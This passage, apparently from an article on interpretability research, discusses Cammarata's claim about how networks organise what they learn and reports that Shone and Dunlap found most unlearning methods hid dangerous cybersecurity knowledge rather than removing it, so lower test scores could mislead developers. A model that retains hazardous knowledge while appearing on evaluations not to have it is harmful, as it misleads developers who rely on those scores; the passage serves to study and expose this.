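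Cammarata's claim is about how networks organise what they learn, so failing to beat the best detector, as SAE probes also failed to do, would be a poor reason to reject it. The same neurons also helped Shone and Dunlap study models that developers had trained to forget dangerous cybersecurity knowledge. Most of the methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge rather than remove it, so a developer who relied on the models' lower test scores could have thought it was gone.
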